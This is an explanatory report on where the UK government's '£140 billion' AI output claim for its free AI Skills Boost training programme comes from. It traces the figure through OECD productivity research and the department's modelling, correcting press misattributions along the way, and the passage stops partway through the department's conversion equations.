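# The £140 billion economic output claim behind the UK's free AI training programme

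## What did the government announce, and what did it claim?

AI Skills Boost is a free artificial intelligence (AI) training programme for workers in the United Kingdom. The government runs it with a group of large companies, which supply courses, and aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. On 28 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then in charge, opened the training to every adult in the country. It also said that wider use of AI could raise annual output by up to £140 billion, about 5% of the national output it had forecast for 2030.

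DSIT published two documents that day. Newspapers and websites got the £140 billion figure from a press release, the UK Government's *Free AI training for all*. DSIT showed how it had reached the figure only in the UK Government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a short explainer of the programme.

### The programme

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the scheme at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025, with an initial target of 7.5 million workers by 2030. The UK Government's press release, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, put this at around 20% of the workforce. Eleven companies signed up: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. They promised to offer free training materials over five years to workers in businesses of any size. The training would focus on everyday use of chatbots and the large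 language models behind them. Starmer also announced £187 million that day for a separate scheme, TechFirst, with most of the money going to pupils, students and researchers.

The UK Government's *Tech giants join government to kick off plans* reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met the companies on 13 June to agree how they would work together and track progress. Seven months later, his successor, Liz Kendall, raised the target to 10 million workers, at least 2 million of them in small and medium-sized businesses (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*). DSIT described 10 million as nearly a third of the workforce, but if 7.5 million workers are 20%, as stated earlier, then 10 million are about 27%. PwC UK (2026), which DSIT appointed as delivery partner, announced its appointment on the day Kendall raised the target, but still gave the old figure of 7.5 million.

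Thirteen more partners joined in January. Four are companies (Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse and Pax8) and five are business bodies, among them the Confederation of British Industry and the Federation of Small Businesses. The others come from the public sector: the National Health Service (NHS), the Local Government Association and two ministries. Adobe (2026) and the accountants' institute ICAEW (2026) announced in June that they were strategic partners too. Many of the companies sell AI products or services, a point that critics raised at once. The Pygge (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s (almost) all-American AI school*, a satirical column in the New Statesman magazine, counted nine American firms and two British ones among the eleven founders. (The British count should be three, since Barclays, BT and Sage are all British.)

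Adults reach the training through the AI Skills Hub, a website that PwC designed with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The Hub is mainly a directory, and by January 2026 it listed more than 660 courses, most of them well beyond the basic level of the new offer. For that offer, DSIT chose a small set of introductory courses that met a benchmark of basic AI skills for work. The benchmark belongs to Skills England, a public body that helps shape training policy, and its chair described it in a blog post the same day (Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*). The courses teach tasks such as drafting text and handling routine administration, and people who finish one receive a virtual "AI foundations" badge. The shortest takes under 20 minutes and the longest about nine hours, according to McCann (2026), in *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers*. The Pygge found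 14 recommended courses on the first day, totalling 2,250 minutes of teaching.

DSIT said in January that the programme had delivered one million courses. Kendall said in *Liz Kendall’s speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the number had reached 1.7 million by April 2026. The target, however, is a number of workers, and one worker can complete several courses. Hardly any of the first million can have come through the Hub, where PwC UK counted just over 2,000 registered users after seven months. The partners teach mostly on their own platforms, and in the explainer DSIT included courses taken by the partners' own employees.

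In July 2026 the government divided the functions of DSIT, the ministry behind the claim, among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office took responsibility for AI strategy, and the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on science and innovation. AI Skills Boost has continued. The business department's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) still cited it as one of the government's programmes on 1 December.

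### The wording of the claim

The £140 billion figure appears once in the press release, in the second paragraph, where DSIT describes "increasing the adoption of AI" as "potentially unlocking up to £140 billion in annual economic output". The words "potentially" and "up to" make the figure a possible maximum, and DSIT ties it to increased AI adoption.

The claimed gain comes from businesses adopting AI. Training can lead to adoption, but a firm that buys AI software to check its invoices has adopted AI even if nobody there has taken a course. Readers understandably confused the two, because the headline is about training and the sentence just before the figure is about giving the workforce the skills to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large advanced economies. DSIT implies that training leads to adoption and that adoption raises output, but its release gives a figure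 only for output.

In its explainer, DSIT estimated that AI adoption could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to economic output in 2030. It separately made a much cruder estimate that the training could add just over £7.5 billion a year, assuming that 10 million trained workers would each produce 1% more. DSIT's figure for the programme is therefore roughly a nineteenth of the £140 billion in the headlines.

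"Up to" therefore covers a wide range, whose lower end is about 40% of the upper. In the explainer, DSIT called the estimate "highly uncertain", but the only hint of this in the release is the word "potentially". The release also gives no date for the gain. A reader could take "annual" to mean that the gain would start soon and recur every year, but DSIT had calculated it only for 2030.

The release ends with three numbered source notes, which cover the million courses, a comparison with the Open University (Britain's distance-learning university) and the rate at which businesses use AI. None of them covers the £140 billion figure. However, *Free AI training for all*, a copy of the text that Burghes posted on a business-support website, has the word "note" in brackets straight after the figure, which suggests that some version of the release cited a source for it.

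Officials did not cite the £140 billion figure consistently. Kendall did not use it in the published text of her speech that morning. Smith instead wrote that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, and executives from Google and LinkedIn quoted in DSIT's press release also cited £400 billion.

### What "annual economic output" means

The output in the claim is gross value added (GVA), the value of what producers make minus the inputs they use up in making it. A bakery that sells £100,000 of bread in a year and spends £40,000 on flour, power and other supplies has a GVA of £60,000. The country's GVA is the sum over all producers, which was about £2,568 billion in 2024 in DSIT's figures. The more familiar gross domestic product (GDP) is GVA plus taxes on products minus subsidies on them, so the two move closely together.

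Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If the bakery has two workers, its labour productivity is £30,000 per worker; DSIT put the UK average at about £77,000 in 2024. If the owner buys a second oven and GVA rises to £72,000 with the same two bakers, labour productivity goes up by 20%, but part of the rise comes from the extra oven. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) for the part of growth that remains after they subtract the contribution of additional labour and capital. A better recipe or a better way of organising the shift would show up in TFP. Forecasts of AI's effects often start from TFP, and adding the effect of the equipment and software that firms will buy gives a larger number for labour productivity. Two estimates of "productivity growth from AI" can therefore differ just because one measures TFP and the other labour productivity.

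To estimate the gain, DSIT added the effect of AI to a baseline forecast of output, which was £2,840 billion for 2030. It built this baseline from the growth forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster.

The word "annual" causes the most trouble, because people describe gains both as a yearly flow and as a total over several years. Take an invented economy in which AI makes a growing difference over three years (all amounts in £ billion):

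| Year | Baseline output | Output with AI | Gain in that year | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 101 | 103 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 102 | 105 | 3 | 6 |

It is accurate to say that AI is worth £3 billion a year to this economy by the third year, or that it has been worth £6 billion in total over the three years. Multiplying the £3 billion by three would overstate the total, because the gain was smaller in the earlier years. Calling it £3 billion of growth a year would also be wrong, because output rose by £2 billion between the second year and the third, and AI accounts for half of that.

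DSIT's £140 billion corresponds to the £3 billion in the table. It is the difference between two scenarios for a single year, 2030. Some other figures are totals over several years. In June 2026, for example, DSIT used the UK Government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* to publicise a Boston Consulting Group estimate of up to £1 trillion over ten years. The wording of the £400 billion "by 2030" figure leaves unclear whether it is a single-year difference or a total.

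### How the press retold it

Some outlets repeated the claim accurately. bne IntelliNews' *UK government launches free AI training to upskill 10mn workers by 2030* (2026) reported that "increased AI adoption" could unlock up to £140 billion in annual output. *Government launches free AI training for all UK adults*, from the trade site SME Web, was equally careful with the figure but misstated the original target as 7 million workers.

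Other reports stated the claim with fewer qualifications. A Sky News story, which also ran as Coast FM's *UK rolls out free AI training, but will it save your job?* (2026), reported ministers as arguing that "improving skills and adoption" could unlock up to £140 billion a year in economic growth. This wording attributes the gain to skills as well as adoption. It also describes a level of output as growth, which read literally would mean output rising by a further £140 billion every year. The Scottish politics magazine Holyrood dropped both "up to" and any mention of adoption. Its article *UK Government aims to upskill 10 million workers with AI skills hub* (2026) attributes the gain to "unlocking the potential of AI" and presents the top of DSIT's range as the estimate.

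Two outlets presented the £140 billion a year as a direct result of the courses. *UK Pledges AI Training for All to Seize $193 Billion Opportunity*, published by the careers site Career Ahead, did so in earnest, attributing the projected sum to the training initiative with no intermediate step. The Pygge did so mockingly, writing that the government expected the money to come from free training and that it would "definitely" arrive, although DSIT had written "potentially". The column also wrongly told readers that the figure rested on the 11 industry partners' own calculations. In the press release, the note about those calculations refers to the million courses, and DSIT modelled the £140 billion itself.

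## Did industry partners calculate the £140 billion?

No, DSIT calculated the figure itself, starting from research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries. The department had already been quoting it for three months when it announced the training. Some of the New Statesman's criticisms still hold, and most of those concern the count of courses, which the partners did report.

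### What the New Statesman reported

The Pygge wrote the column from the press release on the morning of 28 January 2026, while Kendall was still preparing her speech. The column said that the government had not produced the £140 billion figure, which was "based on self-reported calculations provided by 11 industry partners", and that those partners had a clear financial interest in reporting that their technology was "magic".

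The author jokingly claims to be a machine intelligence in low Earth orbit, but the quotation marks and the charge are serious. If the charge were true, ministers would have presented a sales estimate by AI companies as the national benefit of using AI.

The magazine amended the article that same day to correct its claim that American businesses provided every recommended course. Sage, a British company, provides one of them. The amended article kept the attribution of the £140 billion. The New Statesman does not seem to have corrected that attribution since, and DSIT does not seem to have disputed it in public.

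### Note 1

The quoted words come from the first source note at the end of the UK Government's press release, but The Pygge stopped the quotation too early. The note continues, "on AI upskilling they have delivered in the UK since 2025". The number therefore refers to training that companies have delivered, not to the £140 billion forecast of national output in 2030.

The marker's position is consistent with this. DSIT put "(Note 1)" in the fourth paragraph, at the end of the sentence about one million courses. The £140 billion figure appears two paragraphs earlier and has no marker.

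The mistake is easy to make because the note begins "This number" without identifying the number. To a reader who went straight from the £140 billion to the foot of the page, the note would seem to refer to that figure.

DSIT's explainer mentions the 11 companies under a heading about what the programme has achieved so far, next to a count of 1,001,147 completed courses. It gives the £140 billion under a separate heading about AI and UK productivity. DSIT started from the OECD's estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It then converted those rates into pounds in its own "additional analysis", using the OBR's growth forecasts and the official figure for GVA in 2024. None of the inputs came from a partner company, and DSIT published the equations, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

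### The figure before and after the announcement

DSIT had published the £140 billion figure well before the partners handed over their course data in January 2026. The evidence therefore does not rest solely on the explainer, which a sceptic might say DSIT wrote to defend its own press release.

On 21 October 2025 the department asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, a plan unrelated to training that would let firms try out AI products under supervision with some regulations relaxed. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the consultation document, says the OECD's estimate, "if fully realised", could be equivalent to £55 billion to £140 billion of output each year by 2030. The footnote cites only the OECD's paper.

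DSIT updated that web page in December 2025, so someone could have added the figure late. But the PDF of DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* has the same sentence, and a government press release settles the matter. *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, issued on 21 October with no later changes listed, already equates the OECD's upper estimate with £140 billion. Four weeks later, Lloyd (2025) gave the range as £55 billion to £140 billion of GVA in 2030 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords written answer on behalf of the government.

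Given these dates, the figure cannot have been based on the January course data. A company may still have advised DSIT earlier, since the partnership began in June 2025. But the £140 billion can be calculated entirely from DSIT's published inputs.

Ministers continued to credit the OECD after the column appeared. Lloyd (2026) cited "OECD analysis" for the range in *Artificial Intelligence* on 17 March, and again on 28 April in an answer with the same title (Lloyd, 2026). In June, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) repeated the range, with one footnote to the OECD's paper and another to the explainer for the method. The response addressed proposals from business figures whom ministers had appointed to promote AI in their industries. Reeves used the top of the range the same month in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption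 Summit*.

| Date | Statement | Amount | When the gain arrives | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | DSIT, call for evidence | £55–140 billion | Each year by 2030 | OECD |
| 21 October 2025 | UK government, press release | £140 billion | No date | OECD |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd, Lords answer | £55–140 billion | In 2030 | OECD |
| 28 January 2026 | UK Government, training press release | Up to £140 billion | No date | None |
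| 28 January 2026 | DSIT's explainer | £55–140 billion | In 2030 | OECD, with DSIT modelling |
| 17 March 2026 | Lloyd, Lords answer | £55–140 billion | By 2030 | OECD |
| 28 April 2026 | Lloyd, Lords answer | £55–140 billion | By 2030 | OECD |
| 8 June 2026 | UK government, policy paper | £55–140 billion | By 2030 | OECD, and the explainer for the method |
| June 2026 | Reeves, speech | Up to £140 billion | By 2035 | OECD |

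The training press release is the only one of these statements that credits nobody. It is also the one that most journalists read.

The OECD estimated growth rates, and DSIT converted them into pounds. Most of the other statements do not separate these two steps, so a reader could easily think the OECD had published the £140 billion figure. DSIT appears to have first shown the conversion in the explainer. Before then, the footnote in the October consultation led to a paper about growth rates, with no explanation of how officials had converted them into pounds.

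The October press release is misleading in another way. In it, DSIT wrote that AI could improve productivity by up to 1.3 percentage points "every year", and that this was worth £140 billion. An extra 1.3% of 2024 output is about £33 billion, and in DSIT's modelling the gain reaches £140 billion only after several years. Reeves then moved the date back by five years and left the amount unchanged. The Pygge was wrong about where the figure came from, but the government had also been careless with it.

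Two trade publications reported the January documents correctly. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, linked the 11 partners to the million courses. Public Sector Executive's *AI training* attributed the £140 billion to "Government estimates", which is correct but incomplete.

### Could there have been another version of the press release?

Government departments often send journalists embargoed copies of announcements, and the text can change before it goes online. The Pygge may have had an embargoed copy with differently numbered notes.

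The bracketed "note" after the £140 billion in the copy that Burghes posted is a trace of another version. The same word follows five more claims there:

- the million courses
- the comparison with the Open University
- the share of workers who feel confident using AI
- the share of businesses that use it
- the gap between the smallest firms and the largest

The release on the government's website has only three notes. If DSIT had once numbered all six notes in order, the £140 billion would have been Note 1 and the courses Note 2. A journalist who saw that numbering in the text but the shorter list at the end would have matched the £140 billion with the partners' calculations.

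This is conjecture. Burghes did not reproduce the notes, and no embargoed version with different numbering seems to be public. Such a version would explain the mistake but would not make the attribution true. In Burghes's copy, the £140 billion and the course count each have a marker, which suggests that each had its own source. The note's wording about upskilling that companies "have delivered" fits the courses, whatever its number.

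### What the partners did report

The partners contributed the count of 1,001,147 completed courses to the announcement. It covers all the AI courses the 11 companies had delivered since June 2025, from introductory AI literacy to advanced training in data science and machine learning engineering. The learners included the companies' own employees, customers, clients and other users of their platforms. DSIT also counted courses from One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive, so some learners were government staff.

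A "course" can be almost any length. In her speech that day, Kendall mentioned six-week online courses and hands-on workshops for people in marketing or finance as examples. Each completion presumably counts once, whether the course took six weeks or 20 minutes.

The count also does not separate training the programme caused from training that would have happened anyway. A bank that had already planned to teach its staff to use a chatbot could add those courses to the total.

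Outsiders cannot check any of this because DSIT declined to publish a breakdown by partner or by course, citing commercial sensitivity. Without one, they cannot tell how many of the completions were by the partners' own employees, how many were at beginner level, or whether one or two companies account for most of them. The total passed a million by 1,147, or about 0.1%, so a slightly narrower definition would have put it below a million.

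Other figures in the same press release show how much such counts depend on what a company chooses to include. The head of Microsoft UK said his firm alone had already trained more than 1.5 million people in the country in AI, about 50% more than the number of courses all 11 partners had reported together. A Google executive put her company's total at 1.2 million people since 2015. Neither executive defined these figures, which probably cover longer periods and, in Google's case, other kinds of training.

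In May 2026 an MP asked DSIT how it tracked the number of people who had taken courses and the number of courses it had delivered through the AI Skills Hub. The reply of 5 June, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes no method. DSIT said the Hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April, repeated the January figure of over a million courses, and promised an update shortly. Three days later the UK government published the April count of 1.7 million.

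The reply allows a rough check. Registrations on the Hub had risen by about 64,000 since PwC's count of just over 2,000 in January, while the number of courses completed had risen by about 700,000. If the Hub's new users had completed all of those, they would have averaged about 11 each in three months. People may be able to follow the Hub's links without registering, but the partners' own platforms still seem to have supplied most of the total.

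*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from a junior minister at DSIT, states that the partners deliver the training at no cost to the government. This removes one obvious motive for inflating the count, but it also means DSIT has no invoices to compare the count with.

### The partners' interest

The Pygge was right that many of the partners stand to gain from wider use of AI. One of the beginner courses that FE Week found on the Hub teaches Gemini for Google Workspace, and people who learn a company's software are more likely to keep using it. The Pygge counted just 30 minutes of teaching from a British firm across all the recommended courses. The column also cited data from Tussell, a firm that tracks public spending, showing that the government had spent more than £10 billion over ten years with the American companies in the partnership. That sum covers purchases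 of all kinds, most of which probably had nothing to do with AI training. It is evidence of close commercial ties, but not of who calculated the £140 billion.

DSIT is not a neutral source either, because it runs the programme and its press office chose the top of the range for the announcement. Readers still have reason to examine the modelling closely if the figure came from the government, but it is a different reason from the one the column gave.

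The objection about companies' interests applies much better to the industry-funded £400 billion estimate that the Google executive and Smith cited that day.

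## How did the OECD estimate what AI could add to UK productivity?

Economists at the OECD multiplied three numbers: how much AI speeds up a task, what share of work consists of tasks it can speed up, and what share of firms will be using it intensively by 2034. They estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over ten years. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast firms will adopt AI. The adoption figure is also the weakest of the three for the UK, because the economists had no comparable British data and had to estimate the starting level of adoption.

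*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) takes a method that three of its four authors had first applied to the United States and extends it to the whole G7. The OECD published the paper on 30 June 2025, three weeks after Starmer announced the training programme. Ministers who credit "the OECD" are citing work by four members of its staff. Their October 2025 summary for SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, includes the usual disclaimer that the work does not necessarily represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

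The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated a far smaller gain for the United States, about 0.1 percentage points a year. Filippucci and colleagues applied his method sector by sector because AI can help an insurer much more than a farm.

### How much AI speeds up a task

The first number comes from experiments in which some workers used an AI tool and others did the same work without one. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, a later work by three of the same authors (Filippucci, Gal and Schief), lists seven such studies and the precision of each result. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, which is smaller for more precise estimates.

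| Work and workers | AI tool | Reported gain | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, mostly in the Philippines | AI assistant | 15% more output | 1.5 |
| Business consulting, US | GPT-4 | 39% better answers | 1.9 |
| Emails and other text tasks, UK | ChatGPT | 29% less time | 3.2 |
| Professional writing, US | ChatGPT | 40% less time | 5.1 |
| Coding at Ant Group, China | CodeFuse | 53% more output (log scale) | 7.8 |
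| Coding at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm | GitHub Copilot | 26% more output | 10.3 |
| Coding by freelancers | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time | 16.9 |

For the G7 paper, Filippucci and colleagues assumed a gain of 30% on every task done with AI, which they described as the average of the three most precise estimates. OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of slides for a conference in Berlin, instead describes it as the average of the four most precise. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the three most precise estimates in the table average 28% and the four most precise average 31%. Those four are also the only estimates that don't come from studies of coding, which tend to find the largest and least certain gains.

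The authors consider 30% conservative, partly because they did not convert every time saving into the equivalent rise in output per hour. Someone who needs 40% less time for a task can do 67% more such tasks in an hour, since 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. Converting every time saving this way would have raised the average across the seven studies to above 50%. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and the tools have improved since.

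The 30% figure may also be too high. Researchers tend to test AI on tasks where they expect it to help, and Filippucci and colleagues give this risk as their reason for using only the most precise results. The consulting figure measures the quality of answers on a task chosen because it was within the AI's abilities, and better answers do not translate directly into more output. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, the technical note behind the company's £1 trillion estimate, uses the same basic method but assumes only 15% for sectors where it lacks good evidence. BCG took that figure from 15 results on everyday office work such as scheduling, email and simple writing. Because the OECD model multiplies its three numbers, replacing 30% with 15% throughout would halve the UK estimate.

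Filippucci and colleagues also count time saved as a gain in TFP, reasoning that a task finished sooner uses less computer time and office space as well as less labour. This holds only if workers use the saved time productively, rather than spending it waiting for their next task.

### Which tasks AI can speed up

The second number is AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could make substantially faster. Filippucci and colleagues took it from a 2024 study by Eloundou and others in the journal *Science*, which rated every task in O*NET, an American database of what people in each occupation do. They used the mix of occupations in each sector to work out how much of that sector's work is exposed.

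Each task has two ratings. The baseline rating covers what someone could do faster with a 2023 large language model alone. The second, called "expanded capabilities", also includes what they could do faster with software built on top of such a model. For example, a chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, but it needs software connecting it to the firm's records to check the customer's order first.

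In finance, information technology, publishing and professional services, between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed, depending on the rating. In agriculture, mining and construction the figure is between about 10% and 30%.

DSIT's explainer says the upper estimates, which assume "expanded capabilities", depend on whether firms develop complementary software, with no significant improvement in AI itself. This is closer to the OECD's definition than BCG's description, "expanded future AI capabilities", although the original phrase also sounds like a forecast of much cleverer AI. Much of the complementary software now exists, including the Gemini tools taught on the AI Skills Hub. Both ratings leave out tasks that only models released after 2023 can do, so on this point the estimate is probably too low.

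### How many firms use AI

The third number is the AI adoption rate. Filippucci and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business functions, so occasionally drafting an email with a chatbot is not enough. They needed this strict definition because the model assumes that an adopting firm uses AI for all its exposed tasks. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), a plan for smaller businesses that draws on OECD work, likewise warns that many companies experiment with AI without building it into their main operations, and so see no productivity gain.

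The AI adoption rate varies severalfold depending on the definition used. In an Office for National Statistics survey in early 2026, about 35% of UK firms reported using AI in any form, while 8% said they processed data with machine learning. BCG, which also wanted a narrow measure, used the 8% figure.

National surveys in the G7 differ in the definition they use, the purposes and periods they cover, the industries and sizes of firm they include, and what they count as one business. Filippucci and colleagues adjusted the figures for most countries to make them comparable, but could not do so for the UK and Japan because the data were missing or too different from the rest.

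The OECD filled the gap with a regression, a statistical formula that links adoption to a country's digital infrastructure, the skills of its people and its mix of industries. Putting Britain's values into the formula gave a starting adoption rate of about 5% in 2024. The 5% is therefore an estimate based on Britain's characteristics rather than a survey result. It is also approximate because DSIT read it off a chart in the paper.

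To project adoption to 2034, the authors assumed that AI would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms remain to adopt it. They took the speed from three episodes in the past:

- **Slow:** electricity, which gained about 23 percentage points in ten years.
- **Medium:** personal computers and the internet, which gained about 40 points.
- **Rapid:** mobile phones, which gained about 60 points.

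*Miracle or Myth?* counts from the moment when each technology became easy to use. According to slides by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), that was the launch of the IBM PC for computers and the launch of ChatGPT for AI.

The mobile phone is the most doubtful comparison, and the £140 billion depends on it. According to the OECD's slides, the phone data cover use by individuals, while the electricity data cover businesses. A person can buy a phone in an afternoon, but a bank that wants AI to help approve loans has to change its software, checks and several people's jobs, and probably has to satisfy a regulator too. The OECD's main argument for expecting fast adoption is that the cost of using AI has been falling rapidly, as the cost of computing and computer memory did before it.

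On an S-curve, the starting rate of adoption matters a good deal. In the medium scenario for the UK, adoption rises from 5% to 47% in ten years. If the curve levels off at 100%, a country that started at 3% would reach only about 34% on the same curve, and its gain from AI would be about a quarter smaller. The starting rate comes from a regression on a handful of countries, so it could be off by two percentage points.

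### From tasks to the whole economy

A simplified version of the medium scenario shows how the estimate is calculated. It divides the economy into two sectors, whereas the real model has many. The 23% for the most exposed services is the authors' figure for the UK, and the two exposure rates are round numbers for illustration. The calculation uses the rise in adoption, from 5% to 47%, because firms already using AI in 2024 have had their productivity gain.

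| | Most exposed services | Rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on tasks done with AI | 30% | 30% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in adoption, 2024–2034 | 42 points | 42 points |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of the economy | 23% | 77% |
| Contribution to the total | 2.2 points | 3.9 points |

The 9.5% is 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.42. Multiplying each sector's gain by its share of the economy and adding the results gives a TFP rise of about 6% over the decade. Economists justify this method with Hulten's theorem, which holds that a sector's productivity gain raises national productivity roughly in proportion to the sector's size.

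Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because higher TFP makes investment more worthwhile, so firms invest more. The standard conversion divides the TFP gain by labour's share of national income. With a share of about two thirds, a 6% TFP gain becomes a 9% gain in labour productivity, or nearly 0.9% a year. BCG prefers a share of 57% for work exposed to AI, which would raise the gain to just over 1% a year.

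Filippucci, Gal and Schief's own conversion seems close to the first of these. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), their article on the earlier American study, equated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year with a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points. The same result therefore looks about 50% larger when expressed as labour productivity.

### The three UK scenarios

DSIT's explainer gives the three UK estimates to two decimal places, along with the adoption rates that officials read from the chart.

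| Scenario | Model for adoption | AI capabilities | UK adoption in 2034 | Extra labour productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Baseline | 30% | 0.39 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | Expanded | 47% | 0.97 points |
| Rapid | Mobile phones | Expanded | 60% | 1.27 points |

The medium and rapid scenarios differ only in adoption, which rises by 42 percentage points in the medium scenario and 55 in the rapid one. Both the rise in adoption and the resulting productivity gain are about 31% larger in the rapid scenario.

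The medium scenario assumes a larger rise in adoption and more capable AI than the slow one. The rise in adoption is 1.7 times as large, but the productivity gain is 2.5 times as large, so the expanded capabilities must account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If firms took up AI as fast as people took up mobile phones but had only the plain chatbots of 2023, the gain would be a little under 0.9 percentage points a year. About a third of the top estimate depends on the extra software.

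These are large effects by past standards. Labour productivity in OECD countries has grown by 1% to 1.5% a year in recent decades, so the rapid scenario would roughly double the usual rate. Filippucci and colleagues compare their results with the American information technology boom of the mid-1990s, when computers and communications equipment added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In the rapid scenario, AI would add about as much to UK growth each year for a decade.

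The rapid path was also new in the G7 paper. The earlier study of the United States had only two paths, which ended at adoption rates of 23% and 40%, and its highest main estimate for labour productivity was 0.9 points a year. The G7 paper's highest estimate for the United States was 1.3 points, and the rapid path appears to explain most of the increase.

### Why the UK scores near the top

Britain and the United States have the highest estimates in the G7. Italy and Japan have the lowest, at 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

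The main reason is what the countries produce. The five sectors most exposed to AI (information technology services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services) make up about 23% of the British economy and about a quarter of the American one, but around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bellon, Deb and colleagues similarly call Britain well placed because it concentrates on highly skilled, knowledge-intensive services.

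The other reason is that the authors expect more British firms to use AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula used to estimate Britain's starting rate of adoption already included the mix of industries. A large financial sector therefore raises the UK's estimate twice, once through exposure and again through predicted adoption. If British banks and law firms have been slower to adopt AI than their counterparts abroad, the model would not reflect this.

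### What the scenarios leave out

Adding up the sectors assumes that each keeps its share of the economy. But when a sector becomes much more productive, its share often shrinks, because its prices fall and customers don't buy enough extra to offset this. Economists call this effect Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, for example, TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

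AI could have the same effect on legal services. If solicitors can draft contracts 30% faster, their clients will probably not want 30% more contracts. The country still benefits if some solicitors move to other work that people value. If they cannot move, the price of contracts has to fall much further before clients buy the extra ones, and the national gain is smaller. The authors therefore want governments to make it easier for workers to retrain and change sectors. The American study included scenarios in which workers and capital could not move. The three UK scenarios vary only adoption and capabilities, so they do not show how much such obstacles would reduce the gain.

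The model also assumes that a firm gets the full gain as soon as it adopts AI, even if it does so only in 2033. McElheran and colleagues studied American manufacturers, using census data from 2017 and 2021, in a paper presented at the American Economic Association session *AI and Productivity* (2026). They found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first, especially in older businesses, before longer-term gains arrived. Industrial AI is often tied to machinery, and office software may well bring gains sooner. But even a delay of two or three years would matter for an estimate that covers only ten years.

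However, the model omits a large potential source of productivity gains. It counts existing tasks done faster, but not discoveries or new products that AI might make possible. In their slides, Filippucci and colleagues say that long-run productivity growth depends critically on whether AI speeds up innovation. They also mention the possibility that AI surpasses people at all mental work, but do not model it.

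### The 2026 update

Filippucci, Gal and Schief, three of the four authors, published a new version in 2026, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only the United States. They kept the 30% gain per task, projected the gains for 65 industries and concluded that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They also found that Baumol's disease would reduce the total only slightly if workers and capital can move freely between sectors, or if customers readily switch their spending towards whatever becomes cheaper.

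The top of their range for American TFP gains has risen with each version, from 0.6 points in 2024 to 0.7 in a spring 2025 review article (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, 2025) and then to 0.9. This rise does not make the 2025 G7 figures out of date, because a TFP gain of 0.9 points is worth about 1.3 or 1.4 points of labour productivity, almost exactly the American maximum already given in the G7 paper. The authors do not appear to have published a new UK estimate, so the government is still using the one from June 2025.

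## How did DSIT turn the OECD's growth rates into £140 billion?

DSIT worked out how much extra productivity each OECD scenario would bring by 2034, estimated how much of that gain would arrive by 2030, and applied that percentage to a forecast of national output. The rapid scenario gives £141 billion for 2030, which DSIT rounded to £140 billion. The same equations give roughly £400 billion for 2034, so they cannot support the £140 billion "by 2035" that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, cited in June 2026.

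### The five equations

The OECD's growth rates are averages over the ten years from 2024 to 2034. DSIT wanted an amount in pounds for 2030, six years in, so it had to decide how much of the gain would have arrived by then. It assumed that productivity would rise in step with adoption, so the country would have half its 2034 productivity gain once adoption reached half its 2034 level.

DSIT published the calculation as five equations in the explainer. Here they are in slightly simpler notation, where x is the number of years since 2024 (6 for 2030). The examples use the medium scenario, the only one that DSIT worked through to a result in pounds.

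1. Adoption grows by a constant percentage each year, from A₀ in 2024 to A₁₀ in 2034. The formula is Aₓ = A₀ × (A₁₀ ÷ A₀)^(x/10). For 2030 this gives 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^0.6 = 19.2% of firms.
2. The "adoption adjustment" is that year's adoption as a share of the 2034 level: Sₓ = Aₓ ÷ A₁₀. For 2030 it is 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8%.
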